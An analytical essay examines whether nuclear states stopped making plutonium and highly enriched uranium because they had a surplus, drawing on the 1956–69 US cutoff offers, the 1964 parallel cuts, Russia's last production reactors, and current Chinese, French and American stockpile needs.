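The 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain the timing of Britain's halt and perhaps Russia's, but it cannot explain France's timing or the lack of a declared halt by China. Russia declared its plutonium halt in 1994. Britain announced its own in April 1995, as the conference opened, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely the next month. France waited until 1996, when the extension was secure. China joined the treaty in 1992 and has never declared a halt.

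Diplomacy explains the declarations much better than the halts. The United States had gone four years without making plutonium before Bush announced a halt, and China stopped without seeking public credit. Britain may be an exception, because by one account it stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1995, the year of its declaration. But it already had a surplus, so it gave up little in return for the diplomatic credit.

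### Russia's last three reactors

Russia shows that a surplus alone does not close a reactor. By 1994 it had far more plutonium than its shrinking arsenal needed and had stopped making it for weapons. Yet three reactors in Siberia, two at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, kept producing it because they also heated and powered nearby cities.

In 1997 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, announced that Russia would convert the three reactors to civilian use by 2000. The United States expected to pay more than half of the estimated $150 million cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Vows Not to Make Plutonium for Bombs*. Monitors would ensure that any plutonium the reactors made in the meantime stayed out of weapons. Russia missed the deadline. The Seversk reactors ran until 2008 and the one at Zheleznogorsk until 2010.

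From 1995, these reactors made about a tonne of plutonium a year that Russia had agreed not to use in weapons. The plutonium had no military value and Russia had to store and guard it, but the cities still needed the reactors' heat.

A surplus was therefore not enough to stop production. It may still have been enough to end the military's demand for new plutonium, because Russia stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994.

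The same reactors weaken the safety explanation. According to Smith, in June 1988 Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, called Soviet military reactors "old, obsolete and unsafe" and predicted that they would soon shut down. Three of them ran for about twenty more years. Russia accepted the risk because it wanted the reactors' other output, even though it no longer wanted the plutonium.

### Telling the explanations apart

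Safety and surplus are hard to separate because officials weighed one against the other. Roddis's advice makes this plain: he would have accepted the N Reactor's dangers if the country had needed its plutonium. Let *V* be the value of everything a reactor supplies and *C* the full cost of running it, including repairs, clean-up and the risk of an accident. A government has reason to close the reactor when:

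*V* < *C*

The surplus explanation is that *V* fell, while the safety and cost explanation is that *C* rose. In the United States both happened within a few years, so we cannot tell from the shutdowns alone which change mattered more. A more useful comparison is between reactors whose output the government wanted and reactors whose output it did not.

| Reactor | Did the government want the plutonium or tritium? | Other pressures | Outcome |
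|---|---|---|---|
| L Reactor, 1983–85 | Yes | Lawsuit over safety | Restarted after a two-year delay |
| N Reactor, February 1988 | No | Safety overhaul two months from completion | Mothballed |
| K Reactor, 1988–92 | Yes, for tritium | Serious safety deficiencies | Repaired and briefly restarted |
| Russia's last three reactors, after 1994 | No | Cities needed heat and power | Ran until 2008 and 2010 |

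The history of two American reactors is good evidence for the surplus explanation. Officials fought a lawsuit to restart L Reactor when they thought plutonium was scarce, but they mothballed the N Reactor, with its repairs nearly finished, when they thought they had plenty. The comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl had made the public and officials more cautious in between, and the N Reactor had less than a decade of life left. But its safety had presumably improved since the shutdown, so new safety problems are a poor explanation for leaving it off.

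Watkins's plans for Savannah River also suggest that plutonium was not urgent. In February 1991 he decided to restart K Reactor, defer L Reactor and defer P Reactor indefinitely. If the department had been short of plutonium as well as tritium, it would have had reason to want all three running.

He did call it vital to reopen Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads. The government still wanted to build warheads, but it could make them from plutonium it already had. Department officials had admitted in 1989 that stored plutonium and outmoded weapons could supply thousands of new ones. GAO reported that by 1998 the department was storing about 10,000 pits, the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads, at its Pantex plant. At 3 kilograms each, they would contain about 30 tonnes of plutonium.

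The United States might not have stopped production in 1988 without the safety problems, since Herrington had planned to keep the Savannah River reactors running despite the glut. Safety therefore better explains when production stopped, and the surplus better explains why the government was in no hurry to resume it.

The government's classified warhead plans for 1988 to 1992 would be a stronger test. If the plans required new plutonium while the reactors were idle, safety and cost stopped production that the government still wanted. If they required none, the reactors' faults mainly determined when production ended. For Britain and France, the equivalent evidence would be ministry papers from before the decision to stop that compare plutonium stocks with planned warheads.

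## Cutoff offers and production cuts while arsenals were growing

From 1956 to 1969, American presidents repeatedly proposed that both superpowers stop making fissile material for weapons, even though both were still enlarging their arsenals. This period is better evidence than the American shutdowns of 1988 for testing whether states halt production only once they have a surplus, because the United States already had a surplus by 1988.

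The United States offered a cutoff while it was ahead but before it had all the material its military planned to use. The Soviet Union, which was behind, refused. In 1964 both countries announced production cuts, and the United States quietly stopped making HEU for weapons while its arsenal was still growing.

### Eisenhower's offer

In 1955 the United States withdrew the Baruch Plan, its 1946 scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it could no longer verify that a country had given up all its nuclear weapons. The idea of a cutoff grew out of that failure. Ending production could still put a rough ceiling on stocks, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in its declassified history of the Johnson years.

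President Eisenhower took up the idea of a cutoff in September 1956. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Arthur Radford, told him that without new material "we would have to revise all our war plans". Eisenhower replied that some other way must be found. The first offers, in 1957, tied a cutoff to a suspension of nuclear tests and other measures. The Soviet Union rejected the package and called for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons instead.

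The main argument inside the government came at a National Security Council meeting on 18 February 1960, which Burr documents. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to offer the cutoff on its own. He claimed that the United States had ten times as much material as the Soviet Union, and said a cutoff would preserve that lead. Eisenhower also favored the offer because inspectors would get "broad access all through the Soviet Union", a closed country about which American intelligence knew too little. He feared, too, that many more countries would soon build nuclear weapons, and thought the nuclear powers had to accept some limits to prevent this.

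Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and Nathan Twining, Radford's successor, objected. They wanted nuclear warheads for air and missile defence, which would take large amounts of fissile material. They also worried that world opinion might push the United States into stopping production before inspections were in place, and that a cutoff might cover tritium. Eisenhower answered that losing tritium would weaken Soviet weapons too, and called the objections "one-sided and in a vacuum". But a month later his officials revised the American position to exclude tritium from the cutoff.

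Neither side claimed that the United States had run out of uses for the material. Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, came closest when he advised Herter to argue that the country had more than enough material for the bomber force to retaliate against a Soviet attack. By then, American plants were making enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year, up from about 140 in 1950–51.

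Herter's argument didn't depend on a surplus, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the leading state has a stock *S₁* and adds *P₁* a year, while its rival has *S₂* and adds *P₂*. After *t* years without a cutoff, the ratio between their stocks is:

(*S₁* + *P₁t*) / (*S₂* + *P₂t*)

This ratio falls whenever *S₁*/*S₂* is greater than *P₁*/*P₂*, that is, whenever the leader is further ahead in stock than in output. If the leader starts with ten units and its rival with one, and each adds one a year, the lead shrinks from 10:1 to about 3:1 in three years. An immediate cutoff would keep it at 10:1. The calculation does not depend on how many warheads the leader needs, so a state can want a cutoff while it still has uses for more material.

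A state also gives up much less by offering a cutoff than by halting production, especially if it expects a refusal. In 1958 a CIA representative praised the State Department's disarmament proposals for the impression they would make on allies and uncommitted countries. In June 1961 Smith's successor, George McGhee, thought a cutoff proposal "unlikely" to get anywhere with Moscow but good for America's public image. Burr concludes that most nuclear disarmament proposals from either superpower in this period were non-negotiable.

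Eisenhower seems to have made his cutoff offer sincerely. He defended the cutoff in a secret meeting against his defence secretary and had been making much the same case since 1956, although he never had to prove his sincerity by closing a plant.

### The Perkins Panel and the Joint Chiefs

The government then examined what it would give up under a cutoff. A panel led by James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, studied a cutoff that would begin on 1 July 1963 and reported on 1 April 1961. Its conclusions appear in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff of the Production of Fissionable Materials for Weapons*. The panel did not recommend whether to negotiate.

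It found that planned uses would "quickly exceed" the stock the United States would have by the cutoff date, so the surplus was negative under the earlier formula.

The panel also estimated how much of that stock the country needed to deter an attack. It assumed that the Soviet Union would not develop an effective missile defence, and found that with 25 to 50 percent of the stock in strategic weapons, the United States could absorb a large surprise attack and still kill 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population. The panel said it was not endorsing such a strategy. Whether the United States had a surplus in 1961 therefore depended on what the stock was for. At least half was spare if it was only for retaliation, but the whole stock was too small for everything the armed services had planned.

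Inspection looked affordable. Monitoring the Soviet Union would take about 450 technical staff, 350 of them inside the country, and cost about $10 million a year. Adding the United States and Britain would roughly triple the staff and the cost. Inspectors would need access to declared plants and to any site they suspected. The panel was confident that, with good intelligence, inspectors could limit Soviet cheating to about 2 percent of the 1963 stock each year.

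Over ten years, that would add up to a fifth of the original Soviet stock. If the United States began with a three-to-one lead, undetected cheating on that scale would reduce it to 2.5 to one, so the panel had some reason to call the military risk relatively small.

An earlier study was less encouraging. In January 1960, a joint State and Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, cited an estimate that a worldwide inspection system would need 13,000 people by 1968. Monitoring the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alone would take nearly 370. The two studies covered different systems, so their totals are not directly comparable, but they suggest how uncertain staffing estimates were. The committee also warned that centrifuge plants, then a new technology, would be easier to hide than the huge plants at Oak Ridge.

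The Perkins Panel noted "with deep concern" that nobody had properly studied the military effects of a cutoff. The Joint Chiefs completed such a study in July 1961 and concluded that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous". They estimated that one beginning in July 1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. They set four conditions:

- Inspectors could verify the cutoff effectively.
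- The United States could go on modernising its existing weapons.
- The agreement did not cover tritium.
- An effective ban on nuclear tests accompanied it.

The year before, Twining had feared that a cutoff would leave too little material for American missile-defence warheads. The Chiefs now thought that the Soviet Union would have more trouble building such warheads under a cutoff, because its stock was smaller. They also wanted nuclear superiority to offset the larger armies of the Soviet Union and China, and warned that without a cutoff the Soviet Union might close the gap in battlefield weapons.

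The finding was overtaken later that year, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Chiefs had assumed that the 1958 test moratorium would hold and had said that Soviet testing would nullify their results.

The two studies agree on the main point, that a state can judge itself short of fissile material and still decide that a cutoff would do it no harm, provided its rival would be even shorter of it. In this sense, an advantage over its rival can substitute for a surplus.

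### Why Moscow and London refused

A cutoff preserves the disadvantage of the side that is behind. In a November 1961 paper, the Defense Department, citing intelligence, judged that the Soviet Union would reject a cutoff because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements" and disliked the inspections. In February 1964 the chief Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked ACDA's director, William Foster, why he should expect Moscow to accept when the United States had been making the material for five years longer. Pakistan makes a similar objection today, that a cutoff would keep it behind India.

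Foster replied that the United States was offering to transfer more of its existing material to peaceful uses than it asked the Soviet Union to transfer. By the end of the decade the proposed ratio was 60 to 40. But this did little to make up for how far behind the Soviet Union was. Suppose the American stock was 300 units and the Soviet stock 100, the ratio the Joint Chiefs had expected for 1963. If the United States gave up 60 units and the Soviet Union 40, they would have 240 and 60 left. The gap would narrow from 200 units to 180, but the American lead would grow from three to one to four to one. Equal transfers would have been even worse for Moscow and, according to a 1962 ACDA paper, would have exhausted the Soviet stock first.

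Soviet officials also objected that a cutoff required too much inspection and did nothing to reduce the nuclear threat. According to ACDA's history, they feared it would reveal the size of their stock. It is hard to tell whether they refused for these reasons or because they were behind, since every serious American offer combined inspection with a freeze that favoured the United States. Washington never offered a cutoff without inspectors, or one that let the Soviet Union catch up first, so neither explanation was tested on its own.

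One remark by Nikita Khrushchev does not fit a simple rule that the weaker side refuses a cutoff. During the 1963 test-ban talks in Moscow, he told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the Soviet Union might soon stop production. If he meant it, a state with less material than its rival was considering a halt. But his government kept rejecting a formal cutoff, and the next year he promised much less.

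Britain objected even though it was on the leading side. In April 1958 its officials told the State Department that even a temporary shutdown of nuclear plants "could spell economic ruin", because the country badly needed electricity. But a month later they said Britain could accept a cutoff with proper verification if the United States supplied the material Britain needed to complete its weapons programme. Agreements in 1958 and 1959 made such exchanges possible.

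In June 1964 British officials still said they could not support a cutoff, for "well known reasons", which Burr takes to mean Britain's dependence on American material. By then Britain had stopped making its own HEU for weapons, but it could not manage if the Americans stopped too.

### The parallel cuts of 1964

President Johnson announced the first cuts in his State of the Union message on 8 January 1964. The United States would make 25 percent less enriched uranium and close four plutonium reactors. Merriman Smith (1964) of United Press International reported that Johnson challenged Moscow to do the same. Later that month Johnson offered to close more plants if the Soviet Union did likewise, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

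The Soviet government wanted no inspectors. Johnson had suggested in a private message that the United States might accept inspection of its closed plants, but Khrushchev's reply ignored this. When an American diplomat pointed this out on 2 March, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said he had no further instructions. According to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of documents from the period, he said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". The United States placed one closed reactor under international safeguards, but the Soviet Union placed none.

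The two governments agreed to announce separate cuts on the same day. Johnson proposed this on 9 March, and American officials worried when Khrushchev was slow to answer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, sent just before the announcements, Khrushchev agreed to announce cuts, which he called "not a disarmament measure," but not to match the American figures. He would stop building two large plutonium reactors and reduce uranium-235 production, but he would not say by how much, because he wanted to take account of everything NATO produced and knew nothing of French plans.

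On 20 April Johnson announced that over four years the United States would cut plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent. Khrushchev made his own statement in Moscow, and the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, joined them in general terms. ACDA's history describes Johnson's percentages as further cuts on top of January's. But the speech, as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, makes clear that they included the earlier reductions.

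| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Four reactors to close; output down 20 percent overall | No further work on two large new reactors |
| Enriched uranium | Output down 40 percent overall | A reduction of unstated size |
| Inspection | One closed reactor under international safeguards | None |

Nobody could check the Soviet side of the exchange. ACDA's historians doubted that Moscow had stopped building the two reactors. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, raised the same uncertainty with his colleagues later that year. China said that the United States had deceived the Soviet Union, and French officials called the American action rather unsatisfactory.

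The Americans could accept the cuts without inspection because they were giving up so little. If Khrushchev broke his word, the United States would have lost only production it was already considering ending. But the Joint Chiefs were so wary of a full cutoff that year that they wanted American inspectors, as well as international ones, at declared Soviet plants.

### Were American needs already met?

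Evidence that Washington wanted these cuts for its own reasons predates the exchange. The Press' *American Arsenal* (1963), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a New York Times report, describes a secret White House meeting on 4 May 1962 at which President Kennedy ordered the Defense Department to reduce its orders for warheads by several thousand, mainly small battlefield weapons. By June 1963 the administration was considering much larger cuts in production. These reflected a belief that an arsenal of tens of thousands of weapons was "sufficient and perhaps excessive" for military needs.

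According to the same report, officials had considered proposing joint plant closures at the Moscow talks that July. The proposal lost some of its bargaining value once the press revealed that the United States might close its reactors anyway. Gorbachev's 1989 announcement had the same weakness.

This is a second-hand account of what unnamed officials told a newspaper, and it doesn't compare stocks with planned warheads. But a shift in Congress gives it some support. According to the same report, the congressional committee on atomic energy, which had long favoured expansion, was beginning to worry about the abundance of weapons.

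Only two years earlier, the Perkins Panel had expected a shortage. New production is unlikely to explain the change, because the panel had already counted everything the plants would make up to July 1963. More likely, the plans had shrunk. The panel and Kennedy's officials may also have been measuring different things, since the panel counted what the armed services planned to build and the officials were asking what the country needed. Either way, civilian leaders created much of the surplus by deciding they wanted fewer warheads than the military did.

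The American arsenal still grew by about 6 percent, from 29,463 warheads in 1964 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, according to NNSA's yearly counts. This growth is compatible with a surplus of fissile material, provided the existing stock already covered the extra warheads.

HEU is the clearest example. Johnson's percentages covered enriched uranium in general, but Burr counts a complete halt to HEU production for weapons among Johnson's 1964 decisions. The United States has never resumed that production, even when the Reagan administration expected to add thousands of warheads, so the 1964 stock proved large enough. Officials may not have known that it would be when they stopped, but the halt is still a poor counterexample to the claim that states stop only when they have enough.

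The United States, by contrast, closed only some of its plutonium reactors and kept others running for another 24 years, as one would expect if additional plutonium had become less valuable but not worthless. In 1968 Seaborg reported that seven of fourteen plutonium reactors had closed and that uranium-235 production was down by two-thirds, well beyond the cuts Johnson had announced.

### Losing interest as the lead shrank

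The United States was losing interest in a cutoff even as it cut its own production. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs warned that the Soviet Union would start to close the gap after 1965, and that a cutoff might one day no longer favor the United States. In an October 1965 review, ACDA still judged the United States to be ahead but thought the Soviet Union could catch up during the 1970s.

In 1968, just after the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ACDA wanted Johnson to endorse a cutoff again. The countries that had agreed not to build nuclear weapons expected the nuclear powers to accept limits too. ACDA argued that a cutoff still favoured the United States, since the Soviet stock was half as large. It also expected Moscow to refuse.

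The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed even this gesture. The Chiefs argued that future needs were too uncertain to rule out "significant disadvantage". The *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg) to President Johnson* suggested that the president take credit for the cuts already made and wait for a new study before endorsing a complete halt. Johnson said nothing about a cutoff at that summer's talks in Geneva, the first time in years the United States had not advocated one.

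According to ACDA's history, the reason was that the United States was developing warheads for missile defence and for missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets, which might increase future demand for fissile material. Seaborg later gave more weight to the Soviet Union's progress, writing that a cutoff had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all" as the ratio between the US and Soviet stocks fell. Both changes happened at the same time, and the record does not show which mattered more.

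The size of the lead cannot be the whole explanation, because military opinion did not follow it. Gates and Twining opposed a cutoff in 1960, when Herter put the lead at ten to one. The Chiefs accepted one conditionally in 1961, when they expected a lead of three to one, and resisted again in 1968, when ACDA put it at two to one. These figures come from different officials and may not measure the same thing. Still, military leaders objected most when they had new warheads in mind, and missile defence came up in both 1960 and 1968. A lead made a cutoff attractive to presidents and diplomats, but the armed services still wanted more material.

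In 1968, half of America's plutonium reactors were closed, but American officials would not promise to keep them closed. The Bush administration would not make that promise in 1989 either.

The evidence from these years therefore supports the claim about surplus for actual halts, but not for offers. A state may offer a cutoff before it has all the material it wants if the cutoff would hold a rival further back. The rival has strong reason to refuse until it catches up, and by then the first state may have lost interest. The only halt by a superpower in this period, that of American HEU production, came when officials apparently thought they had enough warheads on order, and neither side stopped making a material it believed it still needed.

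President Nixon's National Security Council discussed the cutoff in March 1969. Gerard Smith, by then ACDA's director, said that the United States still had "quite an edge", but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Earle Wheeler, questioned this. Nixon wanted neither to withdraw the proposal nor to press it, and said, "Let it rest there." In 1982, during Reagan's build-up, it was the Soviet Union that proposed a cutoff at the United Nations.

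## Whether the halts hold when demand returns

If states stopped making fissile material because they had enough of it, each halt should last only as long as the old stock covers the arsenal the government wants. Rising demand is now testing that prediction. China's arsenal has nearly tripled in a decade, France has ordered an increase in its own, and the United States needs material for new warheads and submarine fuel. China has little old material to spare, while France and the United States have several times what their warheads contain.

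### China's shrinking surplus

Zhang, a nuclear physicist at Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of HEU when it stopped production in 1987. He thinks the plutonium would be enough for about 830 modern warheads but the HEU for only about 700, so the HEU would run out first. These estimates imply that each warhead uses about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and 20 kilograms of HEU.

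China's fissile stockpile was more than enough for three decades. China kept its arsenal in the low 200s of warheads until after the military reforms of 2015–16, which created a separate Rocket Force. The arsenal then grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 620, and the Pentagon projects more than 1,000 by 2030.

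The table shows the stock-to-arsenal ratio for each material, using Zhang's figures and assuming that China has produced nothing for weapons since 1987.

| Date | Warheads | Plutonium ratio | HEU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Low 200s (220 used here) | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 2019 | 290 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 600 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2026 | 620 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2030, if the Pentagon is right | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

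An arsenal of 1,000 warheads would need 20 tonnes of HEU, about 6 tonnes more than China has. It would also need about 0.6 tonnes more plutonium than China has.

China's HEU ratio in 2025 was 1.2, the same as the American plutonium ratio in 1988, when Herrington called his country "awash in plutonium". But the American arsenal had stopped growing, and the American surplus would have supplied some 5,000 more warheads. China's surplus would supply about 100, roughly two years' growth at the recent pace. The same ratio can therefore mean ample material or a coming shortage, depending on how many warheads a government plans to build.

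These results depend heavily on how much material each warhead contains, which China keeps secret. Kristensen and colleagues think the existing stocks might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. That would require the average warhead to use no more than 14 kilograms of HEU and 2.9 kilograms of plutonium. French warheads probably contain more, about 17 kilograms of HEU and 4 of plutonium, according to estimates in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (2026). With those amounts, China's plutonium would run out first, after about 725 warheads.

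Some analysts see no shortage. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that China had enough material for 3,878 warheads, and another that its plutonium alone would supply 860 to 1,300. On the usual stock estimates, 3,878 warheads would have less than 4 kilograms of HEU and 0.8 kilograms of plutonium each, so that estimate is presumably based on much larger stocks. If it is right, China could reach 1,000 warheads without breaking its halt, and any new production would be hard to explain by a shortage.

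The size of the arsenal is uncertain too. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos that China is still filling. Without those warheads, the arsenal would be about 460 and the HEU ratio about 1.5. The Pentagon's 2030 projection appears to extend the growth rate of 2019–23, although the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024. American intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before, when it judged in 1984 that the arsenal could pass 800 warheads by 1994.

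Zhang also gives a much larger figure for how much fissile material China might want. The other nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold enough material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals, and China's plutonium ratio was in a similar range before 2016. To keep a similar reserve with 1,000 warheads, China would need about 80 tonnes of HEU, which would mean producing 66 more tonnes.

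That seems too high as a measure of need. The American ratio rose because the United States retired thousands of warheads, so it is a poor guide to the reserve a government would pay to build up. At the American plutonium ratio of 1988, 1,000 Chinese warheads would need 24 tonnes of HEU, 10 of them newly produced. The 6-tonne figure is a bare minimum, with no allowance for scrap or spares.

China's record so far fits the surplus explanation. The country could add hundreds of warheads to its arsenal without new fissile material, and nobody has shown that it produced any. Adding a few hundred more would be a harder test, because the existing stockpile may not be enough.

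### New enrichment plants

Zhang suspects that China is already preparing to make more HEU, or has begun. He estimates that by the end of 2026 China will be able to perform about 15.4 million separative work units (SWU) a year, twice as much as in 2020. SWU measure the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. About 5.8 million SWU of that annual capacity will be at Lanzhou, 4.2 million at Hanzhong and 5.4 million at Emeishan, in Sichuan.

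He suspects the Emeishan site. China has offered Lanzhou and Hanzhong for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its civilian nuclear regulator covers both in its annual reports. Emeishan has not been offered for inspection and does not appear in those reports.

Zhang's main argument is that China has more enriched uranium than its power stations can use. Between 2010 and 2025, its plants produced 92.4 million separative work units (SWU) of enrichment, and it imported fuel equivalent to another 54 million SWU. Its reactors needed 88.8 million SWU and it exported about 17 million, which left a surplus of about 41 million. Zhang calculates that without Emeishan, China would still have had a surplus of 32 million SWU.

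That last figure seems to leave out exports. Zhang says Emeishan could have made about 120 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU by 2025 if it had made nothing else. At roughly 200 SWU per kilogram, this would have taken about 24 million SWU. Subtracting that and the exports leaves a surplus closer to 15 million SWU. China still had enough civilian fuel without Emeishan, but by a smaller margin.

The plant has far more capacity than China's weapons would need. Six tonnes of HEU would take about 1.2 million SWU, which the whole site could supply in less than three months once operators had set up the centrifuges for it. The 66 tonnes would take about two and a half years. A state with a large civilian enrichment industry can therefore reverse a halt quickly, and much of the preparation looks like ordinary fuel production.

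The civilian explanation is stronger than Zhang allows. *Problema celor trei corpuri*, the Romanian news site Digi24's account of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes him as saying that Emeishan's expansion has no plausible civilian explanation. Yet in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (September 2026), Zhang calculated that the 110 gigawatts of reactor capacity China's five-year plan calls for by 2030 would need about 14.4 million SWU a year. That is close to the enrichment capacity China will have.

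He also expects civilian demand to reach about 22 million SWU a year by 2035. Lanzhou and Hanzhong can now supply less than half of that, so China would have to keep importing enriched uranium or build more plants. A government that wanted to stop relying on foreign fuel would have a reason to expand Emeishan too. According to the introduction to Zhang's paper, most experts still think China is expanding enrichment for its power stations.

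His case also rests on timing. The China National Nuclear Corporation, the state company that runs the plants, suspended work on Emeishan's third large plant during a slowdown in reactor construction. Satellite images in *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan* (Zhang, 2026) show that work resumed in late 2020, soon after the arsenal began to grow, and that the plant opened in 2023. Builders started a fourth plant in late 2024 and finished it in April 2026. Once it opens, the site will have about 2.5 times its pre-2023 capacity.

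But the company also began new plants at Lanzhou and Hanzhong in late 2024, about the same size and with the same type of centrifuge. Three similar plants started within months of each other could easily belong to one fuel programme. Emeishan's first two large plants opened in 2013 and 2017, before the arsenal grew much, so the weapons build-up cannot be the only reason for the site.

Zhang acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling towers but not how highly the centrifuges inside enrich uranium. Inspectors could settle much of the question by visiting Emeishan, and he urges China to be more open about it. The Chinese foreign ministry says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires and does not want an arms race, according to Digi24. That statement does not rule out producing new HEU, because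 the government decides what the minimum is.

American missile defence may have raised that minimum. Mark Goodman, a former State Department scientist, told the Journal that the more the United States talks about missile defence, the more China fears having too few missiles to deter an attack. President Trump wants a nationwide shield, the "Golden Dome". In 1960 and 1968, the prospect of missile defence also increased American demand for warheads and led the Joint Chiefs to resist a cutoff.

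China's diplomacy is weaker evidence, because China had never declared a moratorium on fissile production, even when it had far more material than it needed. It has long supported a cutoff treaty, but in December 2023 it voted against a UN resolution that called for immediate negotiations and for moratoria on production, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(9) FMCT* (2024). The vote might show that China wanted to remain free to produce more material as its arsenal grew.

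### Plutonium from breeder reactors

The Pentagon has paid more attention to plutonium, and said in 2024 that China would probably need to start producing more of it this decade. The most likely source is a pair of CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu, on the south-eastern coast. These are fast breeders, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reports that the first began running at low power in 2023 and that the second probably started up in the autumn of 2026.

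Much of the useful plutonium would form in the "blanket", a layer of uranium around the reactor core. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, each reactor could make 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Using Zhang's figure of 3.5 kilograms per warhead, the reactors could together supply 75 to 95 warheads a year. They could make up the plutonium shortfall for 1,000 warheads in about two years. The institute also thinks China could use an old military reactor, which could make 160 to 200 kilograms a year.

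Russia's role makes China's breeder reactors a less likely source of weapons plutonium. Russia supplied HEU fuel for the first reactor and apparently for the second, and the terms for its fuel and technology prohibit military use of what the reactors produce. China could later switch to domestic fuel, which might weaken that restriction. Until then, diverting the plutonium would break an agreement with a major supplier.

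China insists that the reactors are civilian, and a country that wants to recycle its spent fuel has a reason to build them. Analysts disagree about how well they would produce plutonium for weapons. The institute calls them an economical and efficient source, while Kristensen and colleagues report that other experts consider breeders extremely inefficient for this purpose.

China must also separate the plutonium before using it. It has finished a demonstration reprocessing plant at Jinta, in the north-west, and is building two more there. Its last report to the IAEA on its civilian plutonium covered 2016, when it had 40.9 kilograms. It stopped reporting just as the amounts were about to become militarily significant. Further reports would have made diversion harder to hide, though they would not have proved that the plutonium stayed in civilian use.

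If China has resumed production, that strongly supports the surplus explanation, because China would have stopped when it had plenty of material and started again when its stock ran low. If its arsenal passes 1,000 warheads and inspectors find no new material, the stock estimates were probably too low. The strongest evidence against the explanation would be China wanting 1,000 warheads, lacking the material, and still not producing it.

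### France's old warheads

France gives the clearest comparison, because it is also enlarging its arsenal. President Macron ordered the increase on 2 March 2026 and said France would no longer publish its warhead count, according to Flatoff's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). It is the first increase since 1992. In the meantime, France had cut its arsenal from more than 540 warheads to about 290, according to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the American think tank CSIS.

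Later that month Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, said the new warheads would use uranium and plutonium that France had kept from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War. She called that stock entirely sufficient. The panel estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of HEU. France's full stocks of 6 tonnes of plutonium and 25 tonnes of HEU would therefore supply about 1,500 warheads, five times the current arsenal.

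If France has only 10 tonnes of HEU, as the 2014 analysis suggests, it could make about 600 warheads, twice its present number and slightly more than it had at the end of the Cold War. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* correctly argues that the end of production in 1996 limits any large expansion, but France could double its arsenal before reaching that limit.

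The closures of the 1990s froze only the supply of fissile material, at a level well above what France's smaller arsenal would need, although CEA (2026), the French atomic energy agency, presents them as a way of freezing the size of nuclear arsenals. But France gave up more than the United States in one respect. It is dismantling both its military reprocessing plant at Marcoule and its HEU plant at Pierrelatte, so it would probably have to build new ones to resume production.

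Vautrin made an exception for tritium, which decays and which France cannot recycle from old warheads. In March 2024, two years before Macron ordered the increase, France announced that it would make tritium in a civilian power reactor at Civaux to replenish its Cold War stock. It has not arranged to resume production of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which it has in surplus.

The comparison with China suggests that the surplus matters, but France and China also differ in other ways. France has publicly promised not to make more material and has torn down its plants, while China has made no such promise and has centrifuges running. Those differences would make a French restart less likely even if France were short of HEU.

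### American warheads and submarines

New American warheads need plutonium cores and highly enriched uranium, and the United States can take both from old stock. It has 38.4 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, enough for about 12,800 cores at 3 kilograms each. A factory making 100 cores a year would take more than a century to use that up, so manufacturing capacity will limit output long before plutonium supply does.

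Weapons HEU also comes from existing stock. According to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), NNSA officials say that standing American policy is not to enrich new uranium for weapons. The country also lacks the means to do so now. Its last enrichment plant free of foreign technology, at Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013, and foreign suppliers restrict their technology to peaceful use.

Other military needs are using up the reserve. American submarines and aircraft carriers run on HEU that presidents declared excess to weapons needs. Nuclear News' *GAO report analyzes nuclear fuel efforts in national security and commercial sectors* (2026) gives the dates by which each supply will run out:

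| Use | Existing supply lasts until |
|---|---|
| Naval reactors (HEU) | The 2050s |
| Reactors that make tritium (low-enriched uranium) | The early 2040s |
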